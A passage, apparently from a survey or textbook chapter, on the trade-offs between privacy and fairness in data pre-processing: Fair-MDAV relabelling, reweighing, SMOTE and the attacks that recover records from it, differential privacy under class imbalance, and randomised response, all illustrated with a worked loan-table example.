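At the same parity gap of 0.02, Fair-MDAV is three points more accurate than PFLR*. But about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 76% accurate and has no parity gap. PFLR* is no more accurate than this trivial model. Fair-MDAV beats the trivial model by three points, and the uncorrected model beats it by nine.

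The comparison also favours Fair-MDAV in two ways. Its figures are the best of more than 200 combinations of set size, τ and direction, selected by their scores on the test records, whereas the PFLR* figures are published results for three values of epsilon. PFLR* also uses differential privacy, which gives stronger protection than making records look alike.

The best setting depends on the measure of fairness. According to González Zelaya, the setting with the parity gap of 0.02 had an equalised odds gap of 0.11, compared with 0.03 for the setting with k = 20.

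Averaging reduces accuracy more than relabelling does. On Adult, González Zelaya reached the best equalised odds scores with an accuracy loss of about 8% with averaging and about 1% without it. Among the averaged versions, accuracy fell more with larger sets, and τ had only a slight effect. The patterns on COMPAS and German Credit were similar, though the German Credit results were noisy, which is unsurprising because sets of 100 reduce 800 training records to at most eight different averages.

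### "Without any compromises"

González-Zelaya and colleagues write that a curator can improve privacy and fairness together "without any compromises". Their results contradict this if lost accuracy counts as a compromise. Fair-MDAV also lost more detail than plain MDAV at every set size, because the nearest ten people rarely include exactly the required number of women.

Privacy also suffers, because the sex column stays in the table. An outsider who knows an applicant's sex can rule out everyone of the other sex, so a woman in a set of ten has only three look-alikes and a man has five. In Adult, where a third of the people are women, a set of ten has three women and seven men. If women were 5% of the table, each set would contain one woman, and anyone who knew her features could pick out her record. The smaller group, which the correction is often meant to help, is less protected. The curator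 can fix this by requiring at least k people of each sex in every set. In the loan table, having ten women in each set would require sets of 25, which would reduce accuracy further.

The t-closeness in these results concerns the mix of men and women, so it does not hide the loan decision. There is a 32% chance that the officers refused all four women in a set of the loan table, and a 2% chance that they refused all six men. Relabelling helps privacy here. With upward correction at τ = 1, a single approved man forces at least one approval among the women, so only about 0.5% of the sets would still show four refused women. An outsider also cannot be sure that an approval is real. But upward correction never turns an approval into a refusal, so any woman still labelled as refused was refused.

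### False labels and the law

If the loan officers were prejudiced, an upward correction moves the labels closer to the truth. The labels in the three test data sets are different, because they record outcomes: whether someone earned more than $50,000, reoffended or repaid a loan. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) puts the parity gap in Adult's labels at 19.5 points. Closing it upward would mean recording about 3,200 women as high earners who were not. (Outcomes can be biased too. Records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest.)

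González-Zelaya and colleagues found that models trained on upward-corrected labels missed fewer true positives but produced more false ones, and that downward correction did the opposite. They consider downward correction harder to justify because it takes from the favoured group without giving anything to the other. That objection is strongest when the bank can lend to everyone it approves. If it can fund only 400 loans, raising women's scores also leaves some men without one.

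Relabelling may also conflict with the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. González-Zelaya and colleagues acknowledge this conflict when records are relabelled without averaging, but argue that averaging makes the data anonymous and so takes them outside the regulation.

That works only if the averaged table is anonymous. Plasencia Palacios, in a thesis on synthetic data, lists the three risks that EU data protection authorities named in their earlier guidance: singling someone out, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about them. An outsider who knows a woman's features can single her out if she is the only woman in her set, and can infer that she was refused if all four women in the set were.

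The bank also starts with personal data, and the GDPR covers the processing that anonymizes them. Fair-MDAV changes the labels after the averaging, but the bank still has the original table and can work out who is in which set. The altered records may therefore still be personal data in the bank's hands, even if they are anonymous for everyone else, so the bank may be wrong to argue that the data were already anonymous when it falsified them.

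The bank has a better defence that does not depend on anonymity. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, so the bank could keep the true decisions in its files and document the altered column as a training target, not as a record of what happened to anyone. This might not be enough everywhere, because Hajian reports that some countries reject data with altered labels.

### Leftover records

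Fair-MDAV discards any records left over when it can no longer fill a set. The loan table has no leftovers, because its 400 women and 600 men divide exactly into 100 sets. The Adult dataset has 16,192 women and 32,650 men. With three women and seven men in each set, Fair-MDAV can fill 4,664 sets, leaving 2 men and 2,200 women. It would therefore delete 14% of the women because the sets round women's share of the data down from 33% to 30%.

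With sets of ten, rounding also removes everyone in any group that makes up less than 5% of the table, because the group's share of each set rounds to zero. González-Zelaya and colleagues do not discuss whose records are deleted. A curator could avoid most of the deletions by using some sets with three women and some with four, though the mix would be slightly less even.

### Later methods

Fair-MDAV handles one protected attribute with two groups. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) presents algorithms that form sets balanced on several protected attributes at once, each with two or more groups. If the curator requires too much balance, there may be no solution. The algorithms only form the sets, so the curator would still have to average the features and check the size of each set.

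Other recent methods replace the records with artificial ones. In *SafeGen*, Pratesi and Guidotti (2025) generate these under privacy and fairness constraints with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate records and keeps the best. They report that handling both goals together gave significantly better results than handling them separately. In *Fair and Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data Generation via Clustering-based Variational Autoencoder*, Adouani and Chelly Dagdia (2025) group similar records into 10 to 25 clusters, add noise during training, and generate new records for each cluster. They train a second model to predict protected attributes such as age or ethnicity from the new records, and train the generator to prevent this. The method needs no labels, so it involves no relabeling. As with other methods of this kind, the reliability of the result depends on how well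 the second model predicts.

Giddens, Lang and Liu (2024), in *SAFES*, handle privacy and fairness in separate steps. They first generate a differentially private table and then apply a fairness method to it, such as one that changes features and labels at random within limits. The order matters because later changes to a differentially private table cannot weaken its guarantee unless the curator goes back to the original data. The curator can therefore try several corrections without further loss of privacy. Giddens and colleagues report much better fairness with a relatively small loss of usefulness.

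Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared corrections made to such private tables, during training, and to a finished model's outputs. Changing the outputs tended to give the steadiest balance between fairness and accuracy, but a curator who only releases data cannot do that. Reweighing, which gives some records more influence than others, was the most reliable of the methods that change the data, though it often reduced accuracy. It leaves the labels unchanged.

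## Resampling and reweighting under-represented groups

A curator can change how much each record counts by weighting it, repeating it or leaving it out. Unlike relabelling, this doesn't make any record false. Some methods also add synthetic records that resemble the rare ones. All of these methods give rare records more influence on the model, which often makes it easier for an outsider to detect that those records were in the training data.

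### Outcomes, groups and combinations

A data set can have too few records for one outcome, one group, or a particular combination of the two. The loan table has fewer approvals than refusals, fewer women than men, and only 100 approved women. The table below shows the weighted counts after different corrections, with the total kept at 1,000.

| What the curator balances | Approved men | Refused men | Approved women | Refused women | Men's approval rate | Women's approval rate |
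|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| Outcomes | 375 | 250 | 125 | 250 | 60% | 33% |
| Groups | 250 | 250 | 125 | 375 | 50% | 25% |
| All four combinations, equally | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| All four combinations, by reweighing | 240 | 360 | 160 | 240 | 40% | 40% |

Balancing outcomes is the usual remedy when the model has to find rare events. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of spam, which made up 3% of Twitter posts in 2009. A filter that lets everything through would be 97% accurate but catch no spam. In the loan table, however, balancing outcomes raises both approval rates and widens the gap that disadvantages women from 25 points to 27.

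Balancing groups leaves each sex's approval rate unchanged. It can help when the labels are right and the model fits a small group poorly, but the improvement may be slight. In postcode X, men still outnumber women four to one after balancing, so a model without a column for sex estimates an approval rate of 45% there instead of 46%, while the women's actual rate is 25%.

Only the last two rows close the gap, because only they set the weights by sex and outcome together.

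### Reweighing

The weights in the last row come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each record's weight depends on its group and its outcome:

$$W = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group, outcome})}.$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In the loan table, 40% of the records are for women and 40% are approvals, so the expected share of approved women is 16%. The actual share is 10%, which gives a weight of 1.6. Approved men get 0.8, refused men 1.2 and refused women 0.8. With these weights, the approval rate is 40% for each sex, and the overall rate stays at 40%.

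Reweighing also stops postcode from acting as a proxy. The weighted approval rate is 40% in both postcodes (224 out of 560 in X and 176 out of 440 in Y), whereas relabelling by postcode pushed the two rates further apart.

If a model has a column for sex, the weights have the same effect as setting separate pass marks for women and men. An approved woman counts twice as much as a refused one, so every woman's odds of approval double, while the men's odds fall by a third. If the bank approves everyone with a weighted score of at least 50%, a woman needs an unweighted score of 33% and a man needs 60%. Kamiran and Calders designed the method for decision makers who are not allowed to use the protected attribute in decisions, so they use sex to compute the weights and then withhold it from the model.

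Without that column, reweighing can have almost no effect. In the version of the loan table with steady incomes, weighting lowers the approval rate for people who have one only from 83% to 82%, and the rate for everyone else stays at zero. A model that uses income therefore still approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The weights make sex and outcome independent in the training table, but new applicants have no weights, and more of the men have steady incomes.

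*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares these fixed weights with weights adjusted by an evolutionary search and finds that the benefit depends on the fairness objective.

### Who pays for the correction

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighing on simulated data, so they knew the labels were right. For each of six conditions, they generated 3,000 data sets, each with 10,000 people in two groups. An event such as an illness affected 10% of one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other. They trained models with and without weights, and the models had access to each person's group.

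Reweighing cut the statistical parity gap from about 4 points to 2. It also narrowed the gap in false negative rates (the share of true cases that a model misses), but partly by missing more cases in the group that was ill more often. When that group was a 20% minority, reweighing raised the share of its cases that logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing, and better detection in the other group accounted for the rest.

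Reweighing distorts the rates of small groups more because the weights pull both groups towards the overall rate, which is close to the larger group's rate. In the simulation, the odds for the group with more illness fell by 23% when it was the minority and by 7% when it was the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points with all six kinds of model, so a curator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. With a decision tree, reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points where there had been almost none.

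Whether this is harmful depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, which doctors may under-record in minority groups because they screen those patients less often. If the records miss cases, those groups look healthier than they are, and reweighing partly corrects the error by raising their predicted risk. If the records are complete and a minority really is ill more often, reweighing makes the model miss some of its patients. The table alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

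### Repeating, dropping and inventing records

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the table, randomly drawing 240 approved men, 360 refused men, 160 approved women and 240 refused women. Some records then appear more than once, and others not at all.

They also propose preferential sampling, in which a model ranks the records and the curator duplicates or drops those closest to the line between approval and refusal. In their experiments this cut discrimination effectively with little loss of accuracy. It has the same weakness as relabelling, though, if the ranking relies on a proxy. If the model ranks by postcode alone, the curator drops 60 refused women from X and 60 approved men from Y, and duplicates 60 refused men in X and 60 approved women in Y. Each sex now has an approval rate of 40%, but X and Y still have 260 approvals among 560 records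 and 140 among 440 respectively, so a model trained on postcode would be unchanged.

Balancing a very rare outcome requires more drastic changes. If another table of 1,000 loans contains 20 cases of fraud, the bank could include each fraud case 49 times or keep only 20 of the 980 ordinary loans. Repeating the fraud cases makes the model more likely to memorise those 20 people, while dropping ordinary loans discards 98% of them.

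SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds new cases instead of copies. It picks a rare record $x_i$, picks one of its nearest rare neighbours $x_j$ (usually among the closest five), and places a new record at a random point on the straight line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

If one fraudster was 30 and earned €20,000 and another was 40 and earned €30,000, SMOTE might add one who was 35 and earned €25,000. The model then learns from a region of plausible fraud cases instead of a few isolated points. The original SMOTE paper has nearly 40,000 citations, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a built-in SMOTE component (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025, *SMOTE and Mirrors*).

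### Why rare records are easier to detect

Membership inference attacks usually check whether a model is unusually confident about a person. This works best when a single record noticeably changes the model's output.

Suppose five women have identical features, the officers approved one of them, and the model scores each person by the approval rate among people with the same features. These women score 20%, but would score 0% without the approved woman's record. Reweighing raises their score to 1.6 out of 4.8, or 33%. Removing the approved woman's record would now lower the score by 33 points instead of 20, so its presence is easier to detect. If the five people were men, reweighing would reduce the approved man's effect from 20 points to 14.

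Even without weights, group size affects how much a model depends on each record. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) derives that, under simplifying assumptions, a record's effect on the model's output is proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group. When a model learns a small group's pattern from only a few people, each of them has a large effect on what it learns. An earlier study of face images, *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019), describes how models overfit minority groups, which makes the models less accurate for new members of those groups and makes the members in the training data easier to identify.

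Suleymanov and colleagues attacked models trained on ten versions of six public data sets and on one artificial set. They split each data set into four subgroups by protected attribute and label. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most vulnerable to the attacks, whichever fairness method the researchers applied.

On average, reweighing itself reduced the attacks' success slightly but steadily. This is consistent with the example of the five women, because a weight adds influence only relative to similar records. If all of a small group's records get heavier together, much of the effect cancels out. Suleymanov and colleagues also suggest that a better fit for the group makes its training records harder to distinguish from new ones. Their results are averages over subgroups, so an individual with an unusual combination of features and a large weight could still be worse off.

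### Attacks on SMOTE

SMOTE creates a more serious problem, because its invented records are built from real ones. Ganev and colleagues tested it on eight standard data sets with 336 to 11,183 records and 6 to 32 columns. The imbalance ratio (the number of common records per rare one) ranged from 8.6 to 130. They considered an outsider who could access a model, the augmented table (the real records plus the invented ones), or only the invented records.

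| What the outsider can access | Attack | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the real records only | Membership inference | AUC 0.58 |
| Model trained on the augmented table | Membership inference | AUC 0.68 |
| Invented records only | Membership inference | AUC 0.93 |
| Augmented table | Telling real rare records from invented ones | Precision 1.00, recall 1.00 |
| Invented records only | Recovering the real rare records | Precision 1.00, recall 0.85 |

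An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. Precision is the share of the attack's answers that are right, and recall is the share of real rare records it finds.

The last two attacks use only geometry and need no outside data. Every invented record lies on a straight line between two real ones. If three points in the augmented table lie on one line, the middle one must be invented, and removing all such points leaves the outsider with the real records. If the bank releases only the invented records, the outsider can still find the lines, which meet at the real records because each real record is an end point of several lines. Both attacks ran in under three minutes per data set on a laptop.

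The attack needs enough invented records to reveal the lines, so rarer groups are more exposed because SMOTE invents more records for them. With imbalance ratio $r$ and $k$ neighbours, SMOTE places an average of $(r-1)/k$ invented records on each link from a rare record to a neighbour. In a data set with a ratio of 8.6 and five neighbours, that is about 1.5 per link, and the attack recovered 43% of the real records. In all four data sets with a ratio above 20, it recovered every rare record. The bank's fraud table has a ratio of 49, which gives almost ten invented records per link with five neighbours.

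Ganev and colleagues prove these results under a few assumptions. All features must be continuous numbers, no three real records may lie on one line, and for the recovery attack SMOTE must use at least three neighbours. The assumptions turn out to matter little in practice:

- On two data sets that mixed numbers and categories, the attacks ignored the categories and still worked almost perfectly.
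- With only two neighbours per record, average recall fell to 0.52, but every recovered record was still real.
- Tiny amounts of random noise, up to one ten-millionth, hardly helped. Noise of a hundred-thousandth or more defeated most of the attack on the one data set they tested.

Ganev and colleagues expect noise at that level to harm the model too, but did not measure the effect. Variants of SMOTE that place new records anywhere in a region, rather than on a line, would probably also resist the geometric attacks. Neither change makes the data safe, because membership inference does not depend on exact lines.

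### Why the usual check misses the leak

Synthetic data can leak personal information even when its records are, on average, far from any real one. Curators often measure the distance to the closest record, which is how far each synthetic record lies from the nearest real one, and conclude that the data do not copy anyone if the average is large enough. But a synthetic fraud case halfway between two real ones can be far from both. It reveals little by itself, and the leak comes from how several synthetic records line up, which the average distance does not measure.

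Ganev and colleagues turned the distance measure into an attack that tries to link two halves of a real record using the invented data. It succeeded only 16% of the time on average, on the same tables from which the geometric attack recovered 85% of the records. They also trained a classifier to tell real records from invented ones, another common check. Almost none of the records it labelled real were real, because such a classifier relies on differences in the overall distribution, which SMOTE imitates well.

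Developers of newer synthetic data generators have used SMOTE as a baseline and presented their own methods as protecting privacy because the generated records lie further from the real ones than SMOTE's do. According to Ganev and colleagues, this comparison shows very little about privacy.

### Keeping the augmented table private

If a bank uses its invented records only for training and never releases them, the geometric attacks fail because they need the table. This does not fully protect the people in the table, because outsiders can still query the model, and the AUC of 0.68 in the experiments came from attacks on models alone. The increase over 0.58 varied widely between data sets. The AUC did not rise for the data set with the lowest imbalance ratio, but it rose from 0.79 to 0.97 for a set of solar flare records.

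These figures are for a strong outside attacker. For each target, Ganev and colleagues trained 200 classifiers, half with the target's record and half without, and attacked up to 100 rare records per data set. Suleymanov and colleagues, who averaged over whole subgroups, found that adding artificial records to balance the data sometimes reduced the risk and sometimes raised it. The bank therefore cannot assume either result for its own data.

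A bank that reweights its records should also be careful about leaving the old model online. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, compared models before and after fairness corrections, using three collections of face images. Under existing attacks, the corrected models leaked less than the originals. But an outsider who could query both versions could tell much more accurately who was in the training data, because the correction had changed those people's scores differently from everyone else's. Tian and colleagues corrected the training algorithm and not the data, but access to a bank's models from before and after reweighting would allow the same kind of comparison.

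### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits one person's effect on the probability of any output to a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Training algorithms meet this limit by adding enough random noise to hide the most influential record. Resampling increases the influence a single record can have, so training needs more noise to meet the same limit.

Copying is the simplest case. If the fraud table includes each fraud case 49 times, removing one person removes 49 rows. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee weakens in proportion, so if the bank runs an algorithm with an epsilon of 1, a person in the fraud group only gets an epsilon of 49. The factor $e^{49}$ is so large that the guarantee is worthless. To restore an epsilon of 1 for that person, the bank would have to run the algorithm with an epsilon of 1/49, which takes about 49 times as much noise.

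SMOTE is worse, since one record can be the neighbour of many others and help create invented records for all of them. The number of records it can neighbour grows exponentially with the number of columns. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that if SMOTE only doubles the rare group in a table of 10,000 records and 25 columns, an epsilon of 1 becomes about 213. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual leak may be smaller, but a bank could not promise anything better.

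Weights avoid the copies, but they increase the noise relative to the data. Rosenblatt and colleagues adapted a private form of logistic regression to weights between 0 and 1. In the fraud table, balanced weights are 0.98 for a fraud case and 0.02 for an ordinary loan. The algorithm adds the same noise as before, but the weights add up to about 39 instead of 1,000, so the noise is about 25 times as large relative to the data. Reweighing the loan table increases the relative noise only 1.6 times, because the largest weight is 1.6 and the weights still add up to 625 after all of them are divided by 1.6 to fit the 0 to 1 range.

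Private training of neural networks usually caps each record's influence on every training step, then adds noise scaled to the cap. Weights don't weaken the privacy protection if the algorithm applies them before the cap. But a record that already reaches the cap gains nothing from a larger weight, so the method protects rare records partly by cancelling the extra influence the curator wanted to give them.

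The curator also has to protect the counts used to compute the weights, though this seems to take little of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial tables, used 0.02 of a total epsilon of 1 to estimate how common each outcome was, and the results barely changed. In the same experiments, duplicating records at random made no significant difference either.

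Some noise is unavoidable even without weights. One person can shift the average income of 20 fraudsters 49 times as far as the average of 980 other borrowers, so hiding one person in the fraudsters' average takes 49 times as much noise. For a simple model with two outcomes, Rosenblatt and colleagues show that error from privacy noise grows in proportion to the imbalance ratio, while ordinary sampling error grows only with the square root of that ratio.

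They also reject bagging, in which many models train on random subsets of the data and vote, as a shortcut to differential privacy. The random choice of subsets does provide differential privacy by itself, as earlier work had argued, but at the level of certainty that people normally require, epsilon has to be below 1 divided by the number of records. The output then hardly depends on the data, so the model learns almost nothing.

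### Tests of private learning from rare records

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on the same eight data sets that Ganev and colleagues later attacked, with epsilon from 0.05 to 5. The best method overall learned a differentially private description of the data, drew a balanced artificial table from it, and trained an ordinary model on that table. It ranked first on seven of eight measures. The exception was recall, the share of rare cases found, which rebalancing is often meant to improve. Weighted logistic regression had the best recall by a narrow margin, with its unweighted version close behind. A weighted neural network did worst on most measures. The artificial tables worked only for data with few columns, and they took over 50 hours of computing.

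Suleymanov and colleagues combined private training with fairness methods and measured results for each subgroup. Differential privacy usually reduced membership inference to about the level of chance, but accuracy on rare outcomes fell. In a bank marketing dataset, where most customers have the unfavourable label, they tested reweighing with private random forests. Accuracy for customers with the favourable label fell by about 34 percentage points in one set of runs and by 43 to 52 points in another, where it ended below 5%. The model had almost stopped predicting the favourable label for anyone. Gaps between groups often narrowed, but mostly because results got worse for everybody.

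With a looser privacy guarantee, some people lost accuracy and were still exposed to attacks. In the COMPAS criminal justice data, one small subgroup lost up to 49 points of accuracy at an epsilon of 3 or 5. Attacks on its members still worked better than chance with four of the five training set-ups at an epsilon of 3 and with all five at 5.

### Dropping common records instead

The bank can also balance the fraud table by keeping all 20 fraud cases and a random 20 of the 980 ordinary loans. This creates no copied or interpolated records. Anyone whose record the bank leaves out cannot be detected in the model.

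The fraud cases do not get this protection. Each one now makes up one fortieth of the training data instead of one thousandth, so its influence grows 25-fold. Weighting or copying the fraud cases until the classes are balanced has the same effect. With copying, for example, each fraud case appears 49 times among 1,960 rows, which is also one fortieth.

Dropping records at random strengthens the differential privacy guarantee, because an outsider cannot know whether a given person's record was used. If each ordinary loan has a 1 in 49 chance of selection, training with an epsilon of 1 gives those borrowers an epsilon of about 0.03. The fraud cases, which the bank always keeps, still have an epsilon of 1. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite work showing that the guarantee can weaken when the sampling depends on the data. The sampling does so here, because the number of fraud cases determines how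 many other records the bank keeps.

Dropping records from the larger group works best with large tables. A bank with 2,000 fraud cases among 100,000 loans could train on 4,000 records, half of them fraud, and each fraud case would be only one record in 4,000. With 20 fraud cases, the model would have 40 records to learn from.

### Collecting more records

Collecting more real records from the small group improves both accuracy and privacy. If the bank had 160 women in postcode X instead of 80, the standard error of their approval rate would fall from almost 5 percentage points to 3.4. By the $1/n_g$ rule, each woman's effect on the model would also halve. This fits the results of Suleymanov and colleagues, who found lower membership risk in larger subgroups across all their data sets and models.

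A curator may be unable to collect more records, however. A rare disease may have no more patients, and data protection law limits collection, particularly of traits such as ethnicity or health. Collection also exposes the added people to a privacy risk they did not face before, and more records do not correct biased labels.

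## Adding random noise to the data

Deleting, coarsening and averaging protect people only if outsiders lack the extra information needed to undo the change. Random noise can give a privacy guarantee that holds whatever outsiders already know, but it makes some of the recorded values false. Noise can go into each person's answer before the bank collects it, into an artificial table that a curator publishes, or into the training of a model. Only the first two change the data, but the best-known evidence that privacy harms fairness comes from noise added during training.

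### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two tables, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Researchers call the guarantee "pure" when $\delta=0$. A positive $\delta$ allows outputs that could never occur without that person's record, as long as they are rare. With $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=\ln 3$ (about 1.1), no output is more than three times as likely under one table as under the other. Seeing the output can therefore change an outsider's odds about that person by at most a factor of three.

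A common way to add noise to a published number is the Laplace mechanism, which Shaham and colleagues describe in their survey. It adds noise whose typical size is $\Delta f/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta f$ is the most that one person can change the number. One applicant can change a count by at most 1, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the noise is typically around 10.

Local differential privacy applies the same limit to a single person's answer. Any given answer must be almost equally likely whatever the person's true value is. People add the noise themselves, so they do not have to trust the bank. Google, Apple and Microsoft have deployed such systems (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025, *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*).

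### Reporting sex at random

Suppose each applicant tosses a coin in private before stating their sex. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they let a second toss choose between "man" and "woman". They report their true sex with probability 0.75, which is three times the probability of a false report, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$. This method is called randomised response. On average, it turns the loan table into this:

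| | Reported "man" | Reported "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| True men | 450 | 150 |
| True women | 100 | 300 |
| All | 550 | 450 |
| Approved | 250 (45.5%) | 150 (33.3%) |

An applicant who reported "woman" has a 67% chance of being a woman, compared with 40% for an applicant picked at random. The gap in approval rates between the two reported groups falls from 25 points to 12.1 because each group includes both men and women. If a model scores applicants by the past approval rate for their reported sex, men average 42.4% and women 36.4%, a difference of 6.1 points.

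The gap in decisions can still be large. With a cut-off of 0.4, the bank approves everyone who reported "man", which is 75% of the men and 25% of the women. That 50-point gap is the largest possible, because the total variation distance between men's and women's reports is 0.5.

The cap holds only if new applicants also randomise their answers. If the bank learns their true sex, the same model gives every man 45.5% and every woman 33.3%. With the cut-off, the bank then approves all the men and none of the women.

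The cap also fails if the table has other columns that reveal sex. With postcode included, the distance is 0.6. An applicant who reported "woman" in X scores 42%, and one who reported "man" in Y scores 38%, so the bank approves everyone in X and nobody in Y. It would have made the same decisions if the curator had deleted the sex column.

### Recovering the true gap

Unlike deletion, randomised response lets an auditor who knows the probability 0.75 recover the group totals. If the table contains $M$ men, the expected number of reports of "man" is $0.75M+0.25(1000-M)$. Setting this equal to 550 gives $M=600$. Among the 400 approved applicants, 250 reported "man", and the same calculation gives 300 approved men. The approval rates are therefore 50% for men and 25% for women, so the auditor finds the true 25-point gap without learning anyone's sex.

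Actual reports vary by chance, so the recovered gap has a standard error of almost 6 points in a table of 1,000 applicants and about 0.6 points in a table of 100,000.

A lender can do the same calculation to correct for the noise and make its predictions more accurate. It would then recover the officers' rates of 50% and 25%, which it could apply to any applicant whose sex it knows. This does not breach differential privacy, which leaves group patterns intact. The smaller gap in the noisy table therefore does not mean that the officers treated women better.

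### Studies of local noise

In their 2023 study of local noise, Arcolezi and colleagues found that randomising protected attributes slightly improved fairness at little cost in accuracy. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* reports that stronger noise reduced disparities further, and that randomising several protected attributes worked better than randomising one. One way to randomise several is to treat each combination, such as race and gender together, as one of $k$ possible answers. People then report the truth with probability

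$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, the probability of reporting the true answer is 75% when there are two possible answers but only 25% when there are ten, so at the same privacy level a column with more possible values carries much less information.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that this kind of noise never widens the gap in approval rates between reported groups. With two groups, this is because each reported group is a mixture of the true groups, so its approval rate lies between theirs.

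Adding noise can still make a model's decisions less fair. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) identifies when randomised response improves or worsens three measures of fairness. Noise harms women in the earlier example of a lender whose female applicants are better risks than men with the same finances. The women's true default risk is 10%, and deleting the sex column raises the estimate to 15%. With randomised response the average estimate is 13.75%, so women still look riskier than they are.

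Ghoukasian and Asoodeh looked for the two-valued mechanism that reduces the gap in the data most at a given privacy level. In their solution, members of the larger group report at random, as if by tossing a fair coin, and members of the smaller group tell the truth with probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon}/2$. In the loan table with $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, men report correctly half of the time and women five times out of six:

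| | Randomised response | Optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap by reported sex | 12.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Largest possible gap in decisions | 50 points | 33 points |
| Correct reports | 75% | 63% |
| Standard error of the recovered gap | almost 6 points | 9 points |

The optimal mechanism narrows the gap partly by making more reports false, which also makes the auditor's estimate less precise.

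They tested it on the Adult data and on law school records, where the label is whether the student passed the bar exam, with gender as the protected attribute in both. On the law school data, it nearly halved both the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on exact data. On Adult, fairness improved by at least 2%. The advantage grew as the privacy requirement became looser. Ordinary randomised response changes fewer answers as $\varepsilon$ rises, approaching none. The optimal mechanism keeps randomising the larger group's answers however large $\varepsilon$ is, so some of the gain comes from noise that privacy does not require.

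On COMPAS, the mechanism produced a parity gap of 24.3 points, compared with 26.8 for a method that corrects a finished model's outputs. Both had an accuracy of 68.1%. Even with the mechanism, Black and White defendants still get very different predictions, presumably because the other columns reveal race.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove that training on data with a smaller gap leads to a smaller gap in decisions. The proof covers only classifiers with the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity, and it requires the two data sets to contain the same share of each group. In the loan table, randomised response raises the recorded share of women from 40% to 45%, and the optimal mechanism raises it to 63%, so the proof does not apply there.

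### Noise on the other columns

Fully protecting an applicant's privacy requires adding noise to other features as well as sex. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) shows that differential privacy for a protected attribute, such as sex, can establish fairness, but warns that applying it to the other features may reduce fairness.

For example, suppose that in the table with steady incomes, sex stays exact and applicants randomise their answer about income, again telling the truth with probability 0.75. Of the applicants who report a steady income, 82% of the men but only 56% of the women have one, because steady incomes are less common among women. The past approval rate for those who report one is therefore 68% among men and 47% among women.

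- With a cut-off of 0.4, the bank approves everyone who reports a steady income, and the parity gap falls from 30 points to 15.
- With a cut-off of 0.5, it approves 55% of the men and no women, so the gap rises to 55 points. With exact incomes, that cut-off would have given a gap of 30 points and the same true positive rate for both sexes.

The noise makes income less predictive, so the model relies more on sex. Adding noise to the other features while leaving sex exact therefore risks the same harm as hiding income to reach k-anonymity.

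### Private synthetic tables

A curator can also collect exact records, compute a noisy summary of them, and publish artificial records drawn from that summary. Anyone can then run as many analyses as they like on the published records, but *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that the loss of accuracy may be unequal across protected groups.

Suppose the curator counts the loan applicants by sex, postcode and decision and adds Laplace noise with $\varepsilon=0.1$ to each count. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 both for the 240 approved men in postcode X and for the 20 approved women there. The approval rate for men in X will typically be off by 2 points, and the rate for women by 14. Models trained on an artificial table generated from these noisy counts will learn the women's pattern badly. *Privacy and fairness in machine learning*,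 a survey, describes the same problem in the US census, where villages may get more noise per person than cities.

Small groups can also appear larger than they are, because some noisy counts come out negative and a natural repair is to set them to zero. This raises the average published count for a group of two people to about six but barely changes it for a group of 200. *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on the unfairness that such repairs add. A curator who instead dropped every count below 30 as unreliable would remove the 20 approved women in X from the artificial table about 82% of the time.

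In a study of private synthetic data, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro describe a "Robin Hood" effect, which narrows the difference in size between large and small groups, and a "Matthew" effect, which widens it. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh summarise the study as showing that private synthetic data affects minorities disproportionately. Increasing the number of women in the synthetic data does not prevent this, because the extra records come from the same few unreliable counts and add no information about real women.

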